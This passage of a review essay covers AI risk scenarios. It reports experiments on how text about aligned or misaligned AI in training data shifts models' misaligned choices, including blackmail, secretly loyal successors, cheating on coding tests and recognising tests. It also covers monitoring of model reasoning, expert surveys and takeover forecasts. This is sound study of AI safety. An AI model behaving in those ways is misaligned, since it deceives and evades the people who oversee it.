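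Tice and colleagues tested the idea directly by training several models from scratch that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). These models are far smaller than leading commercial ones.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed, including fictional villains such as HAL. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus millions of machine-written documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents imitated news articles, research papers, textbooks, science fiction and film summaries.

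The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. In one question, based on the passage in *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 designs its successor, the model must choose whether to make its own successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model itself. The added documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions. The researchers used the remaining questions to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

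| Training text | Misaligned answers, situations covered by the added documents | Misaligned answers, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The difference between the first two rows is the best evidence that existing writing about AI makes models behave worse. It doesn't show which writing is responsible, because the filter removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents, including harmless ones, and didn't separate novels from safety research. Adding more documents about misaligned AI raised the rate by only six points in the situations they described and had no effect elsewhere, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains plenty of similar writing.

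Adding examples of AI behaving well helped much more than removing examples of AI behaving badly. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers doing something harmful and decides against it, and a model can't learn from such choices if they aren't in its training data.

The benefit lasted through post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples gave misaligned answers 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, training on dark stories about AI does not always make a model behave worse.

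In a separate comparison, the researchers added public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. These books improved the answers far less than the targeted documents did. Tice and colleagues point out that most of a novel is plot and scenery, and that the targeted documents closely resembled the test. Some of the fall from 45 to 9 per cent may therefore come from that resemblance. The researchers also had the resources for only one training run per condition, and the test involved choosing between two answers, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

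### Do the effects carry over to new situations?

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI researchers tested the same documents on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. They trained one version on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training that might hide the differences.

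On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps between them. That order did not hold on more realistic tests. In conversations, the models trained on either group of documents usually behaved at least as well as the one trained without them. The model trained on documents about good AI did better on a version of the blackmail test, but the one trained on documents about bad AI did better on a benchmark of concern for human welfare. All three had similar average scores on tasks where they acted by themselves, such as coding problems that they could pass only by cheating.

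OpenAI's researchers say they have no good explanation. They suggest that training on text about alignment of any kind may make the subject more prominent to a model, so that it learns good behaviour faster in later training. It may also make models better at recognising tests, in which case the improved scores would be misleading.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic got more encouraging results by training a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described only a difficult conversation with a user. They included the AI character's reasons and feelings as well as its actions. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3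 and 3.

When the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of an AI declining to misbehave in dilemmas much like those in the tests, its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. But training on dilemmas so close to the tests did little to improve behaviour in other situations. A set of conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical problems was as effective on the original tests with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and it also improved results on a broader audit.

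The two companies' experiments differ in too many ways to show why one worked better. Anthropic's documents explained principles and described a particular character, while the ones OpenAI used mostly showed an AI picking an option. Anthropic was also testing methods it had adopted for its products, and it ran the tests mainly on its small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

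Seven months later, another Anthropic team was more cautious. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Failures are also becoming harder to see. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier versions without writing out its reasoning, so researchers can't rely on reading that reasoning to find out which character it is playing. So although good stories are useful as one part of training, a low blackmail score doesn't prove that a model will behave well elsewhere.

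### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also affect the future by influencing its readers' decisions. The bank run in Jedlička's critique is an example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1948 as a belief that comes true because people act on it. Economists and sociologists call a theory or index performative when it helps create the reality it describes, for example because traders use it to set prices.

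A forecast can also make itself less likely to come true. If a warning about an AI-designed pandemic persuades governments to improve their defences, the pandemic may never happen, and the forecaster will look foolish even though the warning helped.

Forecasts are hard to judge when they change what readers do. Suppose a disaster has an 18 per cent chance of happening if nobody predicts it, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts precautions that lower the risk by half a point. A forecaster who publishes 18 per cent will cut the real risk to 9 per cent and be wrong. The only forecast that stays accurate once people have read it is 12 per cent, since 18 − 12/2 = 12. If readers join a dangerous race instead, so that each point raises the risk by half a point, the only accurate forecast is 36 per cent, since 18 + 36/2 = 36.

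A government may try to build superintelligence first if it reads that the first country to do so will rule the world, but it may seek a treaty if it reads that the winner will lose control. *AI 2027* contains both messages. Some investors who sold payment companies' shares after the Citrini memo were probably reacting to it.

None of the experiments measured this process. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines changed survey answers, which is only a first step towards changing what governments or companies do. In the experiments on language models, the text influenced the models directly through training, without anyone having to believe a forecast or act on it. Developers can deal with that effect by changing the training data, but this wouldn't affect a rival government that has drawn its own conclusions from the scenario.

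### Should writers publish fewer dark scenarios?

The argument for publishing fewer dark scenarios is that they may distract the public, provoke a backlash, encourage an AI race or teach models to misbehave. The evidence that they distract people is poor, at least among ordinary readers. The risk of encouraging a race is serious, but it depends on what leaders read about winning, so an author could reduce it while still describing the danger.

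Critch and Tsimerman make the main argument for publishing these scenarios, which is that people can prevent omnicide only if it is common knowledge that it could plausibly happen. Common knowledge requires people to know that others accept the danger, as well as accepting it themselves. An official who thinks colleagues would find the subject absurd may never raise it, and those colleagues may be keeping quiet for the same reason. A public scenario gives them something to refer to.

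People can't plan for a danger that nobody will mention. But hundreds of prominent scientists and technology executives have already warned publicly about extinction from AI, so another general warning adds little. A scenario is more useful if it identifies a step that someone could prevent, such as programming drone fleets to respond automatically when a red line is crossed.

The effect on AI systems is a weak reason for an individual writer not to publish a scenario. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of text about misaligned AI to get an increase of six percentage points. A 30,000-word scenario is about 40,000 tokens, so they added the equivalent of almost 140,000 scenarios. A famous scenario will have more influence than its length suggests, because other people summarise and discuss it, but leading developers also train on far more text than Tice and colleagues did.

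Developers are better placed than writers to solve the problem, because they can filter their data or add good examples without asking anyone to stop writing. A group called Hyperstition supplied hundreds of thousands of stories about aligned AI for some of Tice and colleagues' experiments. Writers who want to help could include an AI that recognises a chance to seize power and gives a convincing reason for refusing it.

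The case for holding back is stronger for one narrow kind of text, detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Tice and colleagues warn that these could help the model work out when someone is watching. A scenario can say that a laboratory caught its AI lying without explaining exactly how the detector works.

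## Which harms does each kind of scenario include and leave out?

Much of the criticism of dark AI scenarios is about framing, meaning which causes, victims and harms an account includes. Two writers who expect the same technology can still worry about different people. One may describe a pandemic that kills everyone, and the other a welfare office whose software wrongly stops payments to poor families.

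The table compares the six main families of scenario. It draws on the leading examples of each:

- *AI 2027* and Critch and Tsimerman's stories for sudden mass death
- Caplan, Clare, and Davidson and colleagues for tyranny
- Kulveit and colleagues, Critch, and Drago and Laine for competition
- the Citrini memo for economic collapse
- Kasirzadeh, and Schroeder and colleagues, for manipulation
- Sotala and Gloor, and Baumann, for extreme suffering

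"Central" means the harm is a main part of the catastrophe. "Mentioned" means it appears as a step, a side effect or a motive. "Poverty" includes job losses. "Labour and environmental costs" covers exploitative work behind AI systems and damage to nature.

| Scenario family | Death | Loss of freedom | Loss of influence | Poverty and inequality | Damage to knowledge and trust | Discrimination | Labour and environmental costs | Harm to animals or digital minds |
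|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden mass death | Central | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Tyranny | Mentioned | Central | Central | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Absent |
| Competition | Mentioned | Mentioned | Central | Central | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Economic collapse | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Central | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
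| Manipulation | Mentioned | Central | Central | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned | Absent | Absent |
| Extreme suffering | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Central |

Discrimination is not central to any of the six families. Kasirzadeh's scenario comes closest, with AI systems that single out some groups for unfair scrutiny. Caplan imagines a ruling party that uses genetic tests to exclude people with the wrong personality, and Baumann lists hatred of another group as a motive for cruelty. Kulveit and colleagues mention Indigenous peoples in North America only as an analogy for what might happen to everyone, and people who already have little influence do not appear as separate victims.

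Labour and environmental harms are not central to any family of scenarios. In Critch and Tsimerman's economic story, the pollution is toxic only to humans. Both there and in Critch's production web, nature matters because people need it to survive. The harms Kasirzadeh describes do not include emissions from AI, and AI's electricity use plays no part in the Citrini crisis.

A scenario can include digital minds without treating their welfare as a main concern. In Critch and Tsimerman's economic story, which belongs to both the mass-death and the competition families, many people come to see robots as an enslaved race, and some countries ban owning them. But the robots' new rights help make humans a powerless minority, so the robots' interests appear mainly as a danger to people. In Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's account of lock-in, the stored minds matter only for their loyalty, and the argument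 would hold even if they were miserable. Sotala and Gloor's suffering machines are in a sense exploited workers, but the table counts them as digital minds.

Critch and Tsimerman are unusually open about what their focus on omnicide leaves out. They exclude extinction through infertility or falling birth rates because they consider killing more abrupt and so more urgent to prevent, and they apologise in case this is a moral failing. They include other ethical problems only as "narrative elements relevant to a potential omnicide", but say this is no judgement of how much those problems matter. They also say little about AI's benefits because they expect companies to advertise these thoroughly.

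These choices still affect what a reader learns. Someone who thinks losing political power would be a catastrophe, even if people had plenty to eat, will find a better account of that loss in Kulveit and colleagues' work.

### How often do researchers name each harm?

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024; latest version March 2026), from a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects published lists of AI risks to see what they cover. The team found 17,288 articles by searching academic databases and preprint servers, following up references and asking experts. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that learns from reviewers' choices to help decide when further screening was unlikely to find anything useful. They read 91 in full and kept 43. Later suggestions from experts added 31 more, making 74 documents with 1,725 categories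 of risk.

The team sorted these risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The table shows how many documents cover each domain and which of its subdomains the fewest documents cover.

| Domain | Documents that cover it | Least covered subdomain |
|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 78% | AI welfare and rights (3%) |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 77% | Competitive pressure among developers or states (21%) |
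| Malicious actors and misuse | 73% | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (37%) |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 70% | Unequal performance across groups (16%) |
| Privacy and security | 67% | Security weaknesses in AI systems (34%) |
| Human–computer interaction | 52% | Overreliance and unsafe use (33%) |
| Misinformation | 47% | Loss of a shared view of reality (16%) |

The typical document covers eight of the 24 subdomains. Misinformation is the least covered domain, and AI welfare is the least covered subdomain, discussed in only two documents. Risks that arise when several AI systems interact, such as secret cooperation between them, appear in 7 per cent of documents.

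These lists and the scenarios emphasise different risks. Unfair discrimination appears in 63 per cent of the documents, more than any other subdomain, but it is not central to any family of scenarios. Competitive pressure, which drives one family of scenarios and much of the plot of *AI 2027*, appears in only 21 per cent.

The counts do not measure importance. Slattery and colleagues note that the repository does not record how likely or severe a risk is, or how risks interact. A document that lists both plagiarism and pandemics counts once for each. Kasirzadeh's scenario depends on how several harms combine, so listing those harms separately in the repository would leave out most of what makes it a catastrophe.

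Broad domains can also hide disagreements. The 78 per cent for AI system safety includes documents about ordinary unreliability, and only 49 per cent discuss AI that pursues its own goals against human interests. The documents present 35 per cent of the risks about concentrated power as intended and 33 per cent as unintended, and leave the rest unclear. Both kinds count towards the same total, although an intended concentration of power resembles a coup and an unintended one resembles gradual disempowerment.

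The categories partly reflect their origin in a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models. The team adapted that taxonomy and had to add a domain for system safety because so many risks did not fit. The repository still has no separate category for extinction, permanent tyranny or harm to animals. Simon Coghlan and Christine Parker published a detailed account in 2023 of how AI could harm animals, and the repository filed it under environmental harm.

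The rules for including documents also matter. Slattery and colleagues excluded book chapters, commentaries, texts in other languages and work on a single kind of risk. Caplan's chapter on totalitarianism would be excluded both as a book chapter and as work on a single risk. The included documents are also not independent, since three of the most cited come from overlapping groups of researchers led by Laura Weidinger and describe some nearly identical risks.

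Researchers have used the same categories to sort more than 1,000 laws and policies, according to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk subdomain* analysis identifies the five least covered subjects as AI welfare, interactions among AI systems, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm. Concentration of power appears in 41 per cent of the risk lists, so researchers name this danger much more readily than lawmakers address it.

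The researchers used a language model to do the sorting. CSET reports that they chose it by comparing five models with human reviewers on six documents, so small differences between subjects mean little. But the gap is a reason to worry about the tyranny scenarios, where the harm comes from people the law has failed to restrain.

### Three pictures of the future

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relationship between science and society, uses the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". A vision becomes an imaginary when many people share it, institutions build it into their budgets and rules, and people act on it in public. A national plan to lead the world in AI could be one, unlike a novelist's private idea of the future. The definition mentions only desirable futures, but Jasanoff's work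 also covers feared ones, which guide institutions because people want to avoid them.

In *The Stories We Govern By* (August 2025), Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev apply this idea to AI risk. They cite a comparison of national AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which present AI as inevitable and disruptive. Governments then invest on that assumption, and their investments create pressure to deliver what the strategies promised.

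Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three short manifestos. One comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI fears that a superintelligence with its own goals would disempower and destroy humanity. Because everyone would be a victim, the account largely leaves out differences between rich and poor, or between people whom AI already harms and people who benefit from it. MIRI therefore calls for an international agreement to stop or strictly control AI development, with a global "off switch". Oldenburg and Papyshev think this would give most of the power to technical experts and central authorities, leaving ordinary people out of the decision.

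The second manifesto is by Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm a16z. He fears stagnation and regards regulators as the main threat, so the policy that follows is deregulation. He believes that technology can solve any material problem and that markets are "how we take care of people we don't know". He expects growth to benefit everyone eventually, so he leaves out the people it harms along the way, such as a worker who loses a job and never finds one as good. He dismisses many critics as Luddites or communists.

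The third comes from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Its researchers fear that AI will strengthen existing inequalities. They want marginalised communities to be paid to help choose research problems, carry out the work and publish the results. They also defend the right not to build a harmful system. Their approach is much less useful for addressing disasters that do not follow existing inequalities, such as a pandemic that kills rich and poor alike.

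Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three groups treat the future as fixed unless people adopt their preferred remedy. They give too little weight to this condition. MIRI's researchers predict disaster if nobody stops the development of superintelligence, but they could consistently believe that people can stop it, just as a doctor can say that an infection will be fatal without antibiotics and believe that the patient can be saved. The criticism is fairer when a group treats its own remedy as the only one, because that discourages people from looking for others.

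The researchers see traces of these visions in official policy. A 2023 order by President Biden set a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, on the assumption that more computing power means more danger. A 2025 order by President Trump describes AI as a contest for global leadership and treats rules mainly as obstacles. The European Union's AI Act, which critical scholarship on present harms helped shape, places systems in risk categories in advance. Britain's AI Security Institute studies both loss of control and more immediate problems such as misuse and bias.

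This is evidence of resemblance more than of influence. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know whether the ideas reached officials through lobbying, the media or some other route. They also examined only one text from each group. Someone who shares MIRI's fear of extinction might still reject its policies, as Kokotajlo and colleagues do when they recommend slower development under a treaty.

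### Do extinction stories serve AI companies?

Critics on the political left often say that extinction stories help the companies that build AI. The technology writer Paris Marx argues that people should fear AI systems that affect workers and citizens, and dismisses the idea of human-like computers enslaving humanity. According to Wennerberg, Marx has called apocalyptic predictions a "science fictional storyline" that makes companies' products seem powerful and their ordinary harms seem minor.

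*What we don't talk about when we talk about AI*, published by the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity that works on poverty, points out that some of AI's makers have promoted both the frightening and the hopeful predictions. Both present AI as uniquely powerful and complicated, which suggests that governments should consult the people who built it. A call centre worker who has to follow an AI system's instructions all day may know more about its effects, but neither kind of story gives officials a reason to consult that worker.

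In their 2024 article *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to ideas from the eugenics movement, which sought to improve humanity through selective breeding. They argue that talk of safety and benefiting humanity helps AI developers avoid responsibility for systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who criticised AI hype in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, apply similar scepticism to politicians. In a May 2026 episode of their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, they discussed a panel that the US senator Bernie Sanders had hosted on the existential threat of AI. Bender called the video of it "a horrifying artifact". Sanders fits the wider charge poorly, though, because he has spent decades campaigning against corporate power and inequality,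 and his panel shows that someone can take extinction seriously without wanting to help technology companies.

Investors have also accused people who warn about AI of self-interest. In an essay, a16z calls the fear of AI a moral panic and compares the people promoting that panic to the "Baptists and Bootleggers" of the Prohibition era. Baptists supported the American ban on alcohol for moral reasons, while bootleggers profited from selling alcohol illegally. a16z suggests that some apparent Baptists are really bootleggers, paid by universities, think tanks and campaign groups to attack AI.

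The two accusations are hard to combine in their simplest forms. If extinction stories are good for the AI business, it is strange that a large investor in AI attacks them so strongly. In a more careful version, fear helps established companies by producing rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. We can test this version by looking at what each group asks for. A company that warns of extinction and then requests a licence few others could obtain would profit from its own warning, whereas MIRI's demand to halt development would destroy the companies' main business.

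Wennerberg assumes that safety researchers sincerely believe their warnings, and suggests that they have trouble convincing others because they discuss the end of humanity in such calm, technical language. If they are sincere, the accusation of bad faith is wrong, but the criticism about effects still applies, since an honest warning can make a product look impressive. Neither a researcher's sincerity nor a company's benefit from a warning shows whether the warning is right.

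The claim that extinction stories draw attention away from present harms needs separate evidence. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this in experiments with individual readers, but they did not test institutions.

### Shared causes and remedies

A common reply to these critics is that present and future harms often have the same causes. According to Slattery and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues' overview of catastrophic risks covers six of the repository's 24 subdomains, none of them about discrimination. A 2023 taxonomy of harms from algorithms by Renee Shelby and colleagues covers ten, including discrimination, but none in the domain of AI system safety. Both papers cover the subdomains on concentration of power and on the large-scale use of AI for surveillance and disinformation, and this overlap gives the reply some support.

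Facial recognition is an example of this overlap. Limits on police use could protect people who are wrongly identified, and could also make it harder for a future dictator to find opponents. Independent auditors with proper access to a system could also check both whether it treats some groups unfairly and whether it has a hidden loyalty to the company's leaders. The tests would be different, but both depend on a legal right to inspect the system.

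Local protesters object to the construction of data centres, and people who fear superintelligence worry about the computing power inside them. At a book event, Wennerberg asked Marx why these two groups had so little to do with each other. A limit on new data centres could satisfy both. But if a company moved a planned centre to a remote place and ran it on clean energy, many of the local and environmental objections would disappear while the risk of AI takeover stayed the same.

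Some remedies conflict. A company might let only a few trusted employees access a dangerous model, to stop thieves or hostile governments from copying it. But communities that want to know how the model affects them need more openness, and Davidson and colleagues warn that restricted access could help a small group seize power. Outside inspectors with secure access might reduce the conflict, but people would still disagree about who should choose them.

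Shared causes do not remove the need to set priorities. A regulator with 20 inspectors has to decide how many will examine hiring software and how many will check whether a model could help build a biological weapon. These shared causes are most useful for choosing the first measures, ones that both groups could support, such as protection for employees who report wrongdoing.

### Which stories are missing?

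In the summer of 2020, Jennifer Chubb, Darren Reed and Peter Cowling interviewed 25 academics from fields including computing, literature, education and ethics about stories of AI. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, they report that interviewees found the usual stories too extreme. AI solves every problem or works like magic in hopeful stories, and overtakes humanity or threatens people's jobs and safety in frightening ones. One interviewee spoke of a "story crisis", in which technology companies and others tell stories to promote their own aims.

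The stories that interviewees found missing were mostly about ordinary life. They mentioned AI that helps with cooking and gardening, cares for old people, teaches music or tracks bird migration. They also wanted more stories about racism, inequality and the environment. Chubb and colleagues argue that such stories get less attention because they are less sensational and so attract less advertising revenue.

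Interviewees also wanted stories that show how the same technology can help some people and harm others. One pointed out that software that detects movement in military drone video can also help analyse hospital scans. Another, whose very poor eyesight meant they would never be able to drive, was eager for self-driving cars, but their partner hated the idea. A third thought that asking whether "we" want a technology was less useful than asking who "we" includes. The developers of self-driving cars want them, but other people whose lives will change have no say.

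The study records what experts believed about popular stories, but the researchers did not check those beliefs against a sample of films, books or news reports. Some of the opinions also look mistaken now. Several interviewees considered human-level AI a subject for science fiction, and one computer scientist said that no system could do anything like what most humans can do. Six years later, AI was out-arguing champion debaters. The case for more stories about everyday life does not depend on human-level AI being far off, since people will need such stories even if powerful AI arrives soon. But the advice to concentrate on AI's present abilities would have left readers in 2020 poorly prepared for 2026.

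People who are left out of stories about AI may also be missing from the data that AI systems learn from. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *AI and the power of narratives* notes that many AI systems learn from incomplete information that includes nothing from the perspective of people with little access to digital technology. Officials who rely on these systems may make poor or discriminatory decisions affecting the people they know least about.

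### What do accounts of present harm leave out?

Accounts of present harm also have gaps, especially when researchers build them from reports of past incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) describes two such taxonomies, one based on 499 publicly reported incidents and the other on 135 incidents involving chatbots. The first covers 15 of the repository's 24 subdomains, an unusually high number. But by Slattery and colleagues' coding, neither covers AI that pursues its own goals, AI with dangerous capabilities or concentration of power.

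Incident reports leave out some harms partly because of how they are compiled. A list of incidents cannot include a coup that has not happened, and it may never include a slow loss of influence, because such a loss does not happen on a particular day. Incident reports are good evidence about harms that are sudden, visible and already occurring, but much weaker evidence about harms that are gradual or unprecedented.

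A focus on unfair treatment can also miss dangers from systems that work fairly. An automated police force could treat every ethnic group equally and still obey a president who refuses to leave office. Hiring software could choose the best applicants without prejudice and still become so good at the jobs themselves that employers stop hiring people. Removing bias would improve both systems in one respect, but it might also make governments and companies more willing to rely on them.

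The welfare of animals and digital minds receives little attention in either kind of account, though Coghlan and Parker's work on animals is an exception. Critics who focus on present harms are right that AI systems affect real people now, while nobody knows whether any machine can suffer. That justifies giving people priority over machines, but not over animals, whose ability to suffer is much less doubtful.

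Refusing to build a system can also harm people. The interviewee with poor eyesight would lose a chance to travel independently if campaigners stopped self-driving cars. DAIR's approach could account for this by including disabled people in the decision, but they might disagree with other affected groups, such as taxi drivers, and a commitment to listen to communities does not settle what to do when their interests conflict.

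Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend a "pragmatic" approach, in which governments record the harms that AI causes, compensate victims and adjust their rules as they learn. This would help people who now have little chance of redress. The obvious objection is that some catastrophes might give no useful warning. Oldenburg and Papyshev reply that their approach can include careful forecasting, and that regulators made nuclear power safer by learning from accidents such as those at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. But those accidents left regulators alive and able to change the rules. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that a loss of control over AI might allow no second attempt, and leave open whether the comparison with nuclear power holds.

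## How likely are these futures, and how have past scenarios fared?

### Detail and probability

Each event a writer adds to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten events, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. The result depends heavily on how likely each event is.

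| Chance of each step | Chance that all ten happen |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Detail makes a story more convincing because each event seems to explain the next. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that both this break and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion was only one of many possible reasons for a break.

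Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that specific hypotheses are valuable even when a particular one is unlikely.

A catastrophe that could happen in several ways is more likely than any single scenario for it. If there were five independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Ruling out one route would lower the total to about 19 per cent. If the routes were not independent, the total for all five could range from 5 per cent, if they always happened together, to 25 per cent, if no two could happen together.

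A step can also fail without changing the ending. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal an American model, which increases the pressure to race. If the theft never happened, a second American company could create the same pressure. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps therefore gives the probability of that exact story and understates the probability of its outcome. A critic can also use this method to make almost any event look unlikely, by dividing it into enough steps and giving each an 80 per cent chance.

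### Surveys of experts

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett compared different routes to disaster in a 2021 survey. They invited 135 researchers who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied, a response rate of 56 per cent. The survey described five routes:

- a single superintelligence takes over
- many AI systems that seek influence take control
- people gradually lose control as AI pursues goals that are easy to measure
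- AI makes a catastrophic war more likely or more destructive
- people deliberately misuse AI

The researchers were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of five routes was to have led to it. On average they considered the routes about equally likely, but individuals disagreed widely and had little confidence in their answers. The survey therefore doesn't support writers who treat one route as the obvious danger. It is also little help in estimating the overall risk, because the researchers were told to assume a catastrophe.

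Katja Grace and colleagues asked a much larger group in late 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They received answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15 per cent of those they contacted. The survey listed 11 possible developments and asked how much concern each deserved over the next 30 years. These worried the most people:

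| Development | Share who thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI spreads false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI makes economic inequality worse | 71% |

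These ratings measure concern, which combines how likely something is with how bad it would be. They suggest that the typical AI researcher in 2023 worried more about manipulation and tyranny than about an AI escaping control.

Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the answers depended on the wording. The median estimate was 5 per cent for AI advances causing such an outcome, but 10 per cent for people's inability to control AI causing it. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but the result looks like Tversky and Kahneman's, where naming a cause made an outcome easier to believe.

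The Forecasting Research Institute compared experts with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions about world events, in a 2022 tournament described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the institute's later study of 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent.

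The first estimate is about 170 times the second, but the institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the estimates don't show how opinion is distributed among experts in general. Talking to one another hardly changed their minds. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring them closer together, but one of the best was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Much of their disagreement was about timing, since the groups were much closer about the next thousand years, giving 30 and 40 per cent chances that AI would do severe harm to humanity, such as a major fall in population or very low wellbeing.

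The institute has since set up a standing panel that it surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's members as computer scientists, economists and other specialists, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In the first results, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how soon they would come. The panel can show whether the same people change their minds, which one-off surveys like Grace's can't.

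The panel's ninth survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covers several of the scenario families. Panel members estimate the chance that a catastrophe from any source will kill more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and the chance that AI will directly cause one. Other questions cover smaller AI disasters, losses from cybercrime and whether large economies will become less democratic. A permanent tyranny or a gradual loss of influence might kill few people, so a low estimate for mass death would be weak evidence that either is unlikely.

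Wording has caused trouble here too. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its first report because of an error in interpreting one question. The question asked panellists to predict how other people would judge AI progress, not how likely that progress was.

### Forecasts from the autumn of 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest at the race to build superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed with Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considered current risks low.

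In November, Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three lectures in Toronto about AI takeover. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him defining takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and anyone who tries to stop them is as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. A week later he gave more estimates to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

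| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated | More than 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Three years | Development continues as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | None stated | Closer to 10% than to 1% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | One year | No slowdown | About a third |
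| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | AI more capable than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Before 2029 | None stated | About 20% |
| Kokotajlo | The same event | Before 2029 | None stated | More than 50% |

Erdil's and Kokotajlo's estimates come from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They are the only two in the table given in response to the same question, so the difference between them reflects a real disagreement. Both men told Patel that the difference was not huge, because even a 20 per cent chance would call for a serious plan.

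An average of the whole table would be meaningless because the estimates cover different outcomes. Hubinger's forecast is about everyone dying, while Christiano's definition of takeover includes futures in which people survive but have no control. If the chance of a takeover were 50 per cent, and one takeover in five killed everyone, the chance of extinction from takeover would be 10 per cent. Two people with the same views could therefore give different numbers because one was estimating takeover and the other extinction.

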